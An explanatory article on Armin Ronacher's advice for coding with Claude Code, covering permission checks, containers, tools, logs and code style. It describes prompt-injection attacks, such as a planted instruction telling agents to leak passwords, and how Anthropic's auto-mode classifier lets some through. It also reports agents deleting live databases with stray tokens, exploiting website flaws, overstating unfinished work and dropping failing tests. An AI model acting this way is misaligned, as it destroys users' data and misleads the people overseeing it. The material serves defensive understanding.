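# Armin Ronacher's "Agentic Coding Recommendations": the advice, its reasons and how it was received

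## The post and the working method it describes

*Agentic Coding Recommendations* is a blog post by the programmer Armin Ronacher, published on 12 June 2025. It describes how he writes software with a coding agent, a program in which a language model repeatedly reads files, edits them and runs commands until it judges a task done. He used Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that runs in a terminal, a text window for typing commands. His advice covers how much freedom to give the agent, which tools and logs to make available to it, which programming language to choose and how to write code that an agent can work on. The advice is based on a few months of his own experience, and he reports no measurements.

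Ronacher created Flask, a Python framework for building websites, and Jinja2, a Python library that fills page templates with data. He was also the first engineer at Sentry, whose software reports errors in other companies' programs, and spent a decade there, according to the 30 June 2025 slides for his talk *Agentic Coding*.

Ronacher wrote the post because readers kept asking about his habits. On 4 June, in *AI Changes Everything* (2025), he had told them that he had mostly moved from Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, to Claude Code, and now worked "almost entirely hands-off". He did not think he programmed any faster, but he felt, without timing it, that he had gained 30% more time in his day because he could make coffee or take his youngest child to the playground while the agent worked. He compared himself to an engineering lead with a virtual intern.

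Some readers felt that Ronacher brushed criticism of AI aside too quickly. On 10 June he replied in *GenAI Criticism and Moral Quandaries* (2025), where he discussed Glyph, a programmer who had written at length about largely opting out of AI and whose experiences with it had all been very bad. Ronacher's had been "astonishingly positive", and he attributed the difference to having learned over time how to use the tools. Two days later he described what he had learned in *Agentic Coding Recommendations*.

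### How a coding agent works

Ronacher assumes that his readers know what a coding agent does. For those who don't, a small example from *How the agent loop works*, part of Anthropic's current documentation, shows it. Claude Code has gained many features since June 2025, but its basic cycle is still the one Ronacher relied on.

A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, which holds a program's login code. A test is a short piece of code that runs another piece and checks the result. Claude Code sends the model the request and a description of the available tools. A tool is anything the agent can run or read, such as a shell script, a test command or a log file. Claude Code also sends the contents of CLAUDE.md, a text file of the user's standing instructions for the project, such as how to start the server or what to name new files. Claude Code loads this file at the start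 of each session because a new session doesn't include earlier conversations.

The model cannot run anything by itself. It produces text, some of which consists of tool calls, or requests for Claude Code to carry out particular actions. In this example, the model's first tool call is to run the tests. Claude Code runs them and returns the output, which shows three failures. The model then uses tool calls to read auth.ts and its test file, edit auth.ts, and run the tests again. The three tests that failed now pass. Finally, the model writes a short closing message without a tool call, which ends the job.

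In Anthropic's example, the first edit works. If one test had still failed, perhaps because a function returned nothing where the test expected a user's name, the output would have contained an error message. The model would have read that message, requested another edit and run the tests a third time. This cycle, in which the model calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next step, is called the agent loop. A bigger job, such as reorganising the whole login module, can take dozens of tool calls.

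The loop explains much of Ronacher's advice. The model gets information about the effects of its edits only from what the tools return, so a command that fails silently gives it no sign of what happened. The model also decides when to stop. Anthropic notes in its glossary that, without a check such as a test suite, nothing but the agent's own judgment determines whether the work is finished. Developers who build their own programs on the same loop can cap the number of turns or the money spent, but neither is capped by default. In the example above, a cap of two turns would have stopped the agent before it edited anything.

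Reading also uses tokens, the units in which language models process text and AI companies count usage. A token is often a word or a piece of one. The context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at one time, has to hold the user's request, the CLAUDE.md file, both source files, the output of every command and the model's own replies. As it fills up, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, a step Anthropic calls compaction. Anthropic warns in *How Claude Code works* that this can lose detailed instructions from early in the session.

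Ronacher says more bluntly in his slides that if you need to compact, you have lost. He advises against a long CLAUDE.md for the same reason, and suggests giving side tasks to subagents, which read in their own context windows and send back only a summary.

In the example, Claude Code can stop and ask the user for approval before it runs the tests or changes auth.ts. This pause is called a permission check. If the user refuses, the model receives the refusal as the result of its tool call and usually tries another approach or reports that it could not continue. The check matters because the agent can run any command that the user could run from the terminal. It also matters because of prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a file or on a web page and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from the user.

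Ronacher turns the permission checks off. A programmer who does that can still run the agent in a container, an isolated environment that limits which files and processes a program can reach. Containers are usually made with Docker.

The agent needs only files and a terminal to fix auth.ts. If the fault appeared only when someone clicked a button on the login page, the agent would also need a way to control a web browser. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect such tools to an agent. Ronacher used it for little besides Playwright, a program that automates browsers. His agent looked things up in a database by running psql, an ordinary command-line program, and he found that good enough.

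### His setup in June 2025

Ronacher paid $100 a month for Claude Code, on the cheaper of two flat-fee plans (the other cost $200). He says this plan was enough because he used only Sonnet, which cost less to run than Anthropic's larger model, Opus, and because he tried to use few tokens by avoiding screenshots and browser sessions where he could. He also says he preferred Sonnet's output to Opus's, but he does not describe how he compared them.

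Ronacher usually gave the agent a whole job and waited for it to finish, rarely interrupting unless the task was small. He therefore used his code editor mostly for final edits. He had even gone back to Vim, an old text editor with no AI features, since the AI now ran outside the editor.

Ronacher described what he did while waiting more fully in his two earlier posts. On 4 June he wrote that he alternated between giving instructions, reading a book and reviewing the agent's changes, and mentioned that Claude was reorganising some code for him as he typed. By 10 June he admitted that he did far more reviewing than programming. He enjoyed it, partly because the novelty had not worn off. He also didn't have to worry, as he would with a colleague, about whether a small complaint was worth the extra burden on the other person, because an agent accepts any number of change requests. He insisted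 that he was still in control and that the quality of the result depended on how much effort he put into guiding the tool.

By the end of the month Ronacher was using Claude Code for many tasks besides programming. His slides, which the agent made, list configuring his computer, reading documentation and browsing the web. With a signed-in browser, it could also advertise his second-hand goods on willhaben, a classified-ads site, working out the price and writing the description from his pictures. He told Claude Code to call Google's Gemini CLI for summaries of very large amounts of code. Gemini CLI had a larger context window but was, in his view, bad at using tools.

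Ronacher had started with GitHub Copilot, moved to Cursor and then to Claude Code, and thought he might be back with Cursor in a month. In a footnote to *Agentic Coding Recommendations*, he writes that he is not advertising Claude Code, which is "just the agent I use at the moment". He names OpenCode, goose and OpenAI's Codex as alternatives that feel similar to use.

He also mentions Devin and Cursor's background agents, which run in the cloud rather than on the programmer's own machine. He had not yet got good results from the cloud approach. In the slides he explains that background agents were too separate from him, which made their work harder to review and their environment harder to improve. The drawback of Cursor's ordinary agents was that they did not keep working for as long as Claude Code.

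### What he expected to last

Near the top of the post, Ronacher warns that he expects it to "age very poorly", because what was true a month earlier barely held when he wrote it. The models have certainly improved since then. In August 2025 the evaluation group METR added OpenAI's GPT-5 to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and found that it succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert a little over two hours. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not give reliable figures above 16 hours.

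Ronacher addresses the problem by sticking to ideas he thinks will outlast particular products. He closes with four of them: simplicity, stability, observability and smart parallelization.

Ronacher's advice on simplicity is mostly about the code itself. He wants the agent to do "the dumbest possible thing that will work", and he prefers the programming language Go for new server projects for a similar reason. He also favours languages and libraries that change little from year to year, because a model is then less likely to write code in an outdated style. His examples are Go and his own library, Flask. Within a project, he is more reluctant than before to upgrade libraries, even though an agent makes the upgrade itself easy.

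Observability, a term from server operations, means how much an engineer can tell about a program's internal state from what it prints and records. For a coding agent, this largely means having logs it can read, which complement the fast tools and clear error messages Ronacher also calls for. Ideally, he thinks, the agent includes useful log output when it first writes new code. Otherwise it adds the messages that would have explained a failure only after the code has failed.

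Parallelization is the principle Ronacher had worked out least. He finds that a single agent is not especially fast, so he would like to run several at once. But two agents that edit the same files or write to the same database can undo or confuse each other's work. A second copy of the project solves this for files. Databases and other running services also need to be separated, and he says he has no great solution for them yet. He suggests watching container-use, an MCP server for having agents run their experiments entirely inside Docker containers.

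## Running the agent without permission checks

Ronacher starts Claude Code with the command `claude --dangerously-skip-permissions`, which turns off its permission checks. He has given the command the alias `claude-yolo`, after the phrase "you only live once". In *Agentic Coding Recommendations* he grants that readers can call this irresponsible and that it carries definite risks. He writes that moving the development environment into Docker is one way to manage them, but he doesn't insist on it. He finds that the agent does "surprisingly well" without a container if you can watch it a bit, though he adds that other people's experience may differ.

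Skipping permission checks lets Ronacher's agent work without interruption. A check causes little delay if the user answers within seconds, but a user who has stepped away comes back to find the agent still waiting on its first question. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes the same problem with the cautious default of that time, which kept users from starting a large task and walking away. Ronacher usually assigns a whole job and waits for the result, which would hardly work if the agent kept stopping for permission.

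Without permission checks, Ronacher can't refuse a command before it runs. Watching the agent is a weaker protection, because someone who sees a deletion can only stop whatever comes next. It is also hard to watch the agent while reading a book, as he habitually does while it works.

Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, summarised Ronacher's June 2025 talk and highlighted the claim that the flag unlocks a huge amount of productivity. Willison had not been "brave enough" to use it, but now planned to do so inside a Docker container, so that nothing too bad could happen. How much protection a container provides depends on what the user puts inside it.

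### What a container does and doesn't protect

Suppose a programmer runs Claude Code in a Docker container with the permission checks off. The agent can change the project folder, has open internet access and holds a token for GitHub, a site that hosts code. The token works like a password and lets the agent act on the programmer's behalf. The programmer asks the agent to update one of the project's libraries and upload the result. It needs the folder to edit the code, the internet to download the library and the token to upload the changes.

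The container is most useful for limiting which files the agent can delete. If the agent runs a deletion command in the wrong place, it can't reach the programmer's photos or other projects. It can still delete the project, because the folder inside the container is the real one on the programmer's machine. Git, a program that keeps a history of a project's files, can restore only what the programmer has saved to that history. The history usually sits in a hidden folder inside the project, so the programmer also needs a copy somewhere else.

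On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, the commenter gk1 responded to *Agentic Coding Recommendations* by suggesting a container for anyone who watches an agent closely for fear of changes they didn't ask for. gk1 disclosed working with the team behind container-use. The suggestion makes sense for unwanted edits, but a container offers less protection against the other risks.

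The container protects only the secrets that the programmer keeps outside it, such as the keys for logging in to other servers. The agent can still read the GitHub token and any password in the project folder, and it can send them out over the open internet connection. Anthropic warns in its documentation that any setup with outgoing network access can leak whatever the agent can read. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* had already argued that isolation must cover both files and the network. The company publishes an example container with a firewall that blocks every address the user hasn't approved. With or without a container, Claude Code sends the files it reads to Anthropic's model, so the project isn't private from Anthropic.

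An attacker could also cause a leak deliberately through prompt injection, for example by putting an instruction on the library's web page for AI agents to publish the project's passwords. The container doesn't stop the model from reading or following the instruction. It only limits what the agent can reach, and in this example the agent can reach both the passwords and the internet.

How often such an attack works depends heavily on the model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. With the permission checks off, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access in Codex. The attacks originally targeted an older Claude model, so attacks tailored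 to the newer ones might succeed more often. Trajectory Labs did not test the Sonnet model that Ronacher used in June 2025.

The container doesn't limit what an agent can do on GitHub, because GitHub carries out any request the agent's token allows. A token that can only upload to one project is therefore much less dangerous than one that can delete all of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists mistakes from the company's internal incident log. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work on a project, from a shared server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, the company keeps the user's GitHub token outside the isolated machine and gives the agent a more limited credential.

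The container also doesn't protect anyone from bad code, because the code is meant to be used outside it. If the programmer merges a faulty update into the project's main version, it will run on colleagues' laptops and the company's servers. Tests and careful code review are the defences against this.

A signed-in browser adds to most of these risks. In Willison's summary of the talk, Ronacher has Claude Code sign in to a browser and click around to find out why automated tests failed. If the user is signed in to an email account and a shop in that browser, the agent can send messages and buy things as the user. Unlike the GitHub token, these logins can rarely be restricted to fewer permissions. Every page the agent opens may also contain a prompt injection. If the agent runs in a container but the browser runs on the user's desktop, the container does not limit the browser. A separate browser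 profile, signed in only to the account the job needs, would reduce the damage.

### Damage through working credentials

In April 2026 a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, said that the agent had found an access token in an unrelated file (Ticong, 2026, *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*). It used the token to delete the data at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. Railway's system then wiped the backups too, according to Tom's Hardware.

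The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours. A short news item, *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* (2026), notes that PocketOS eventually got the data back. Some details come from the chatbot's own account of what it did, so they may be unreliable.

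PocketOS needed a token with narrower permissions and a backup that the same token couldn't delete. A container would not have saved the database if the token had been in a file inside the container. Watching the agent would hardly have helped, since nine seconds is little time to notice the command, understand it and intervene.

Claude Code itself did similar damage to DataTalks.Club, a platform for online courses. Alexey Grigorev wanted to run a second website on the same Amazon cloud setup. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude advised against this, but Grigorev didn't want the cost and trouble of keeping two setups. He used Terraform, a program that can create or destroy a whole set of servers with one command and keeps a file recording what exists.

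According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424*, the trouble began after an outdated version of that file was restored. Claude Code ran Terraform's destroy command, and nobody stopped it. It removed the servers, the database and the database's automatic backups. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data within about a day. Tom's Hardware blames poor supervision, but a permission check would have helped only if Grigorev had realised how much the command would delete.

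In both cases the agent had a working credential for a live system while it did development work. In the same situation in July 2025, Replit's own coding agent had deleted a customer's live database. SFist (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised to separate development databases from live ones.

An agent can also cause trouble on systems the user doesn't own. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes actions that Claude took on other organisations' websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and accessed data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports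 that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide.

Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). These episodes don't show how often an ordinary programmer would meet such behaviour. But a container would not have protected the police department, even if it protected every file on the tester's machine.

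### What Anthropic has added since

Anthropic is stricter about the flag in its current documentation than Ronacher was in his post. It tells users to use the flag only in isolated environments without internet access, and says the flag offers no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions. The first time someone uses the flag in an interactive session, Claude Code asks them to accept responsibility for what happens. Even with the flag on, it asks before certain drastic deletions, such as erasing the user's home folder, but its check can miss some of them and users can turn the prompt off.

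Many people nevertheless turn off the permission checks, as Ronacher did. By Anthropic's count in August 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started this way. The company does not say how many of those sessions ran in a container.

In October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, which lets the user specify the folders and internet addresses that the agent's commands may reach. Claude Code then needs to ask permission only when a command would go beyond those limits. In Anthropic's internal use, this reduced permission prompts by 84%. The sandbox covers only the agent's terminal commands. Claude Code's own file-editing tools and any MCP servers still run directly on the user's machine, so Anthropic does not consider the sandbox sufficient for fully unattended work.

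Auto mode followed as a preview in March 2026. In this mode, a second model called a classifier, rather than the user, approves or blocks actions before they run. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, which could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the contents of files and web pages, which might contain a prompt injection. Ordinary edits inside the project skip this review because the user can inspect and undo them later. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode has been the default for most users since August.

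Its main argument for the change is that people had stopped reading the prompts. Users approve 97% of them. To test how this affected safety, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

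The testers might have read more carefully if they had been working on their own projects. But the result still makes Ronacher's choice look less reckless than it sounds, because permission prompts do little to protect someone who approves almost everything.

In earlier tests, Anthropic ran auto mode's classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that went beyond what the user had authorised. The classifier let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised. A request to clean up some proposed changes, for instance, doesn't give the agent permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In the same tests, the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions.

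The sample of 52 cases is small, and Anthropic is testing its own product. The company says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise use the flag, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reads every request carefully. It still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

By default, auto mode blocks the Terraform command that destroyed Grigorev's servers. It also blocks Claude from launching another agent with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`.

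### Unattended work and review

None of these options shows whether the agent did the job well. A Hacker News commenter called Keats tried Claude Code on a project in the programming language Rust. He wanted to see whether reorganising the code would make it faster, so he had the agent write a full plan, measure the program's speed and then carry on in "yolo mode". It stopped after about half of the plan and reported that the results looked good, although every speed measurement had got worse. A permission check or a container would not normally catch an agent treating an unfinished task as finished.

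Another commenter, dimitri-vs, asked whether people let Claude Code run for ten or fifteen minutes and then read the changes, or don't read them at all. danielbln described a routine much like Ronacher's, which was to state a goal, send the agent off, review the result and ask for corrections, but said it worked only on narrow tasks that weren't very complex. apwell23 answered that people don't review the code because it's boring, and compared the job to that of a pilot watching a plane on autopilot. These are individual impressions, but they point to a weakness in this approach, which is that someone who approves nothing in advance has to do all the checking afterwards, when there is more to read.

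*The Coming Loop* (Ronacher, 2026), written a year after his recommendations, describes a more hands-off way of working, in which an outer program gives the agent a task and, when the agent stops, decides whether the work is finished. If it isn't, the program sends the agent another message or starts a new session. Ronacher had found such loops useful for work that produces no lasting code, such as security scans and experiments to make a program faster, and for translating code from one programming language to another. He had used one to port his template library MiniJinja to Go.

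Ronacher had not had much success with loops on code he deeply cares about, which he says is quite a lot of his code. In his experience, models respond to a local failure by adding a defence, such as a fallback for bad data, when they should change the design so that the bad data can't occur. If every round of a loop adds another defence, the program seems sturdier but becomes harder to understand. He thought hands-off tools were producing worse code than he had been getting the previous autumn, because the agent now worked for thirty minutes or more without a person stepping in. He gives no measurements for this, and says part of his objection is taste. He wants to be able to explain his software to someone else without first having an agent explain it to him.

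## Fast tools, readable logs and simple code

An agent can notice its own mistakes only through its tools, so Ronacher puts a lot of effort into them. *Agentic Coding Recommendations* gives five rules for these tools.

Ronacher's broadest point is that anything an agent can run or observe can be a tool. So if an agent keeps getting stuck, the best fix may be an extra line in a log file rather than a new program.

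Tools also need to be fast and print little unnecessary output. The model can't choose its next step until the current tool returns, and long output fills the context window. Ronacher tolerates crashes but not hangs, because a hung command, unlike most crashes, gives the agent no error message to work from.

His next rule is that a tool must make it clear to the agent when the agent has made a mistake. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026) describes a small trial of this idea. Its author rewrote the warnings of ESLint, which checks JavaScript and TypeScript code for common problems, to include advice on how to respond. The agent could raise a limit slightly for a good reason. It mostly did this sensibly, but it kept raising the limit on how complicated a function could be, and the author later discovered that this warning had no advice attached. This was one project with no comparison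 group, but it suggests that the wording of an error message can change what an agent does next.

Ronacher also wants tools to survive an "LLM chaos monkey". The name comes from Chaos Monkey, a Netflix program that shuts down servers at random to test whether the rest of the system keeps working. An agent may run a command twice or in the wrong folder, and Ronacher doesn't accept "user error" as an excuse for the result. Finally, he wants tools to help the agent find out why something failed, mostly through good logs.

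### The second server and the sign-in email

Ronacher keeps his important commands in a Makefile, a file that gives short names to longer commands. One of them, `make dev`, starts the services that make up his app. The agent sometimes tries to start these services when they are already running. This would leave two copies of a service on the same port, the numbered address where a program receives requests.

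He made two changes to prevent this. The program that starts the services now records that it is running, so a second `make dev` fails with an error. The program also copies all its output to a log file, which the agent can read.

In the session Ronacher prints, the agent runs `make dev` to try out a new onboarding feature and gets an error that services are already running. It then runs `make tail-log`, finds the site's address in the log and notes that the server has already loaded the latest changes. Next it opens the site in a browser. The error message prevented a second server from starting and gave the agent a reason to check the log.

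In the other example, an app emails new users a link they must click before they can sign in. An agent testing the sign-in page would normally get stuck because it can't open the user's inbox. In debug mode, Ronacher's app prints the email to the log, and the agent learns this from a line in CLAUDE.md. The agent fills in the form in a browser it controls, finds the link in the log, opens it and completes the sign-in without help.

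Willison highlighted this tip the same day in his note on *Agentic Coding Recommendations*. The tip is safe only in a test version of the app, because anyone who could read a live site's log could sign in as somebody else.

### What a slow tool costs

Agents also write small tools during a job, such as a script that tries out a new function. Ronacher contrasts a tool that runs in 3 milliseconds with one that compiles for 5 seconds, takes another minute to start and connect to its database, and prints 100 lines of nonsense.

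He doesn't say how often an agent would run such a tool. Assuming 20 runs, the fast tool takes 0.06 seconds in total and the slow one takes almost 22 minutes. The slow tool also adds 2,000 lines of useless output to the context window. The fast tool speeds up the whole job by a much smaller factor, because the model needs time to produce each step whichever tool it uses. But the slow tool would still add almost 22 minutes to a job that might otherwise take half an hour.

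Sentry's own software was slow to start and hard to fix, so Ronacher added a module that lets the agent test a few lines of code without restarting Sentry. The module watches a folder while Sentry runs. When the agent puts a Python file there, the module executes it inside the running program and writes the result to a log. Ronacher says this wasn't perfect but helped significantly.

### Ordinary programs before MCP

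Ronacher's case against MCP in June 2025 was fairly mild. Claude Code was already good at running ordinary programs, and an MCP server was one more thing that could fail. His own tools were plain scripts.

In July he went further in *Tools*. Command-line programs can pass their output directly to one another, but with MCP the output usually goes back to the model, which then has to call the next tool. MCP also fills more of the context window. He suggests trying the same task with GitHub's MCP server and with `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, but gives no figures for the difference.

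The conversion of his blog is a better example of what he prefers. He wanted to convert hundreds of files from one text format to another, and worried that a model would change some of the wording. So he had the agent write one script to convert the posts, another to compare the old and new web pages, and a third to analyse the differences. The agent started with ten posts and moved on to the rest once the differences were small. Ronacher could review the method and spot-check the results instead of rereading the whole blog.

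By August he had found problems with command-line programs too. Agents struggled with unfamiliar syntax and lost track of programs that stay open between commands. In one test, an agent renamed a terminal session halfway through and then continued as if the session didn't exist. In *Your MCP Doesn’t Need 30 Tools*, Ronacher (2025) proposed an MCP server with one tool, which runs Python code and keeps its state between calls.

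He had Claude use this server to find the fault in a crashing program. This took about 45 seconds and, by his count, about 7 tool calls, although his transcript shows more than a dozen. Claude then saved its steps as a script, which ran in under 5 seconds with a single call. The script only repeats that investigation, so it saves time when a programmer has to debug the same thing again.

In December, Ronacher (2025) reported in *Skills vs Dynamic MCP Loadouts* that he had moved all his MCP tools to skills. A skill is a file of instructions for using ordinary tools. The agent keeps only a short summary of it in context until it needs the rest. Just loading Sentry's MCP server had used about 8,000 tokens. He now had Claude maintain a replacement, which he thought was probably quite buggy, but he could have Claude fix it whenever it broke. Willison (2025) wrote in *Code execution with MCP* that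 he had also stopped using MCP with coding agents, for similar reasons.

### Code that an agent can search

Ronacher explains the reasons for many of his code rules in *A Language For Agents*, from February 2026. An agent often has only a few of a project's files in its context window, and it finds the rest with programs such as grep, which searches files for a piece of text. He therefore prefers functions with long, descriptive names to classes, because a distinctive name is easy to search for. He also advises against inheritance, in which one class takes over behaviour from another, because the inherited behaviour may be in a file the agent never opens.

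He also has agents write plain SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Many programmers instead use an ORM, a library that generates SQL from ordinary program code. When an agent has written the SQL itself, it can match a query in the log to the line that produced it, without first having to work out which ORM code generated the query.

The rule with the most serious consequences concerns access checks, which determine what an application's users may do. Suppose a website lets only managers delete invoices. If the check is in the function that deletes them, an agent adding a way to delete orders is likely to see it and write a similar one. If the check is in a separate configuration file, Ronacher says the agent will almost certainly forget it. Tests might not reveal the mistake, because everything still works for managers. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* describes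 a related problem in an AI-written app, where some sign-in code was in a module meant only for connecting other modules, and anyone adding a new page could easily have missed it.

Ronacher would rather have an agent write code than add another dependency, a library that someone else maintains. He then has fewer upgrades to worry about, but nobody else to find and fix faults in the code.

Ronacher is cautious about upgrades because agents leave comments explaining why they chose one approach over another. After an upgrade the reason may no longer apply, but the next agent reads the comment and continues the old pattern. He has not had success with having an agent upgrade a library and then seeing whether the tests still pass.

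Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. Ronacher's example is a site styled with Tailwind, where short codes for colours and spacing are written directly on each part of a page. An agent can add pages this way for a while, but once the styles have spread across 50 files, Ronacher finds it very hard to get a redesign without breaking things. The programmer should have told the agent earlier to build a component library, a shared set of buttons, menus and other parts.

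Ronacher says only that refactoring should come neither too early nor too late. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* gives a more practical warning sign, which is when small changes start to affect more and more files. In its author's app, changing how users chose a date range affected over 40 files. The author also found that agents will copy a piece of code a third or fourth time unless someone tells them to tidy up.

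### Several agents at once

The server example also shows why Ronacher had no good way to run agents in parallel. Even if two agents worked on separate copies of a project, their servers would try to use the same port. Someone would have to set up separate ports, data and logs for each agent.

In the Hacker News discussion of *Agentic Coding Recommendations*, jpadamspdx described using container-use, the Docker-based tool that Ronacher had suggested watching, to run three copies of an Amazon coding agent on one small web app with the same prompt. jpadamspdx kept the version they liked best and threw the others away. This avoids combining conflicting changes but requires paying for three attempts to get one result. gk1, who was affiliated with container-use, thought parallel agents would become important once people could work reliably with one.

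### Testing the rules

Many of these rules are familiar advice for human programmers. On Hacker News, physicles wrote that fast tools, good error messages and simple code were "what I always want". EdwardDiego said that writing simple code so "the dumb AI can understand it" wasn't much of a selling point. Another commenter, horsawlarway, replied that simple code is just as useful when you work with other people, because developers can hold only so many concepts in their heads.

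fvdessen saw a further advantage. Programmers used to disagree about which code was well organised, but now they could compare how Claude performed on two codebases and show the numbers.

Ronacher made much the same argument five days after his recommendations, in *We Can Just Measure Things* (2025). Finding people who have never seen a library and watching them use it is slow and expensive. An agent starts each new session with no memory of the last one, so a programmer can repeat the test cheaply. Ronacher argues that if agents struggle, people probably do too. He mentions running basic tests like this to choose a programming language, but doesn't give the results.

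The commenter layer8 objected with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. For example, a team could raise its score by filling the code with hints for agents, without making it any clearer to people. layer8 also pointed out that a project with a harder problem would score worse even if its code was just as good. Marazan replied that a team could still follow one project over time. The team would have to keep using the same model, though, since a better one could raise the score without any improvement in the code.

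Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, compared two versions of each of six projects to avoid comparing different projects with each other. Both researchers work for SonarSource and used its code checker to define clean code. They had agents either clean up messy code or make clean code messier without changing the program's behaviour. Claude Code then attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on each version, for a total of 660 runs.

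The agent did about equally well on both, passing 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code. On the cleaner code it used 7 to 8% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Token use varied so much that the agent still used more input tokens on the cleaner version in 11 of the 27 main tasks. The lower token use gives some support to Ronacher's claim that simple code "significantly outperforms" complex code, but these pass rates don't support it.

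Two tasks help explain the mixed results. In one project, the clean-up had replaced two very large functions with short ones that each called about ten named helpers. The agent could search for the right helper and used 35% fewer input tokens. In the other project, the clean-up had added helpers around the main function but left its logic intact, and the agent used 8% more. These results fit Ronacher's advice about descriptive names, but also suggest that splitting code into smaller pieces isn't always worthwhile.

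*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 465 sets of agent-written changes and found that reviewing and fixing them took fewer tokens where the code was in better condition. The typical difference was 91,000 to 360,000 tokens per round, depending on the model. Complicated functions predicted that repairs would take more tokens with every model, but duplicated code did not.

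Messy code may do more harm over several changes than in one. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) had an agent make a second change on top of code that either a person or an agent had written. In one example, both versions passed the first set of tests, but the second change worked only on the human version. The study concludes that agents introduce maintenance problems that grow as people extend the code. Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment would miss such problems because every run began with the same code.

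### Instruction files

Ronacher's sign-in example depends on a line in CLAUDE.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such files help by running four agents on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects, with and without the instruction files the projects' developers provided. The developers' files improved success rates by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance, and raised costs by up to 19%. Files the agents generated slightly lowered success rates, again perhaps by chance, and raised costs by 20% or more.

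General descriptions of a project did not help the agents find the right files sooner, but the agents did follow specific instructions. They used uv, a program that manages Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. A description of the project's folders is therefore probably not worth including, but a line about where to find sign-in emails probably is, since an agent couldn't easily guess it.

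Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no clear effect on success in 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex. Claude Code succeeded in 24 of 45 runs without instructions and 25 of 45 with them. The study was so small that it could detect only a very large difference.

One of Khatri's projects had a test suite that took over 20 minutes, and its instruction file included a warning about this. With the warning, Claude Code ran the whole suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the average attempt took 34 minutes instead of 45. The comparison covered only five tasks and Codex showed no such gain, but this is the kind of saving one would expect from Ronacher's advice about speed.

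### The MiniJinja port

Ronacher describes a much longer job in *Porting MiniJinja to Go With an Agent*, from January 2026. MiniJinja is his version of Jinja2 for Rust, and he wanted one for Go. He had tried this the previous summer but didn't have enough time. This time the agent worked for about ten hours, seven of them unsupervised, and Ronacher spent about 45 minutes on it. He gave 34 prompts and the agent made 1,386 tool calls, or about 41 per prompt. The model usage cost $60.

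The Rust version came with tests that pair an input with its expected output. The agent wrote a program to run the same tests on the Go code, then built the library one part at a time. Every missing feature made at least one test fail, so the agent could always find something to work on next. It could choose a different internal design from Ronacher's as long as the results matched.

Some of the tests check that MiniJinja rejects a faulty template with the right error message. The agent couldn't reproduce the Rust messages exactly in Go, so it gave up on all these "must fail" tests until Ronacher told it to accept approximate matches. He also had to stop it from changing how the library escapes HTML, which keeps text typed by a user from running as code on a web page. He thought that without his corrections the agent might not have finished, or he might have lost confidence in the result.

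Ronacher concluded that a good test suite might be worth more than the code it tests. But translating an existing program is unusually well suited to working from tests, because the old program already shows what the correct results are, while for a new program someone has to decide that first.

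## Go for new backend code, and how readers responded

Fast tools and searchable code help an agent in any programming language, but Ronacher thinks some languages make both much easier to get. In *Agentic Coding Recommendations* he strongly recommends Go for new backend projects. The backend is the part of an application that runs on a server and handles its data. He says he compared agents' performance in different languages on his own work, but he doesn't describe the tasks or publish any figures.

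### His reasons

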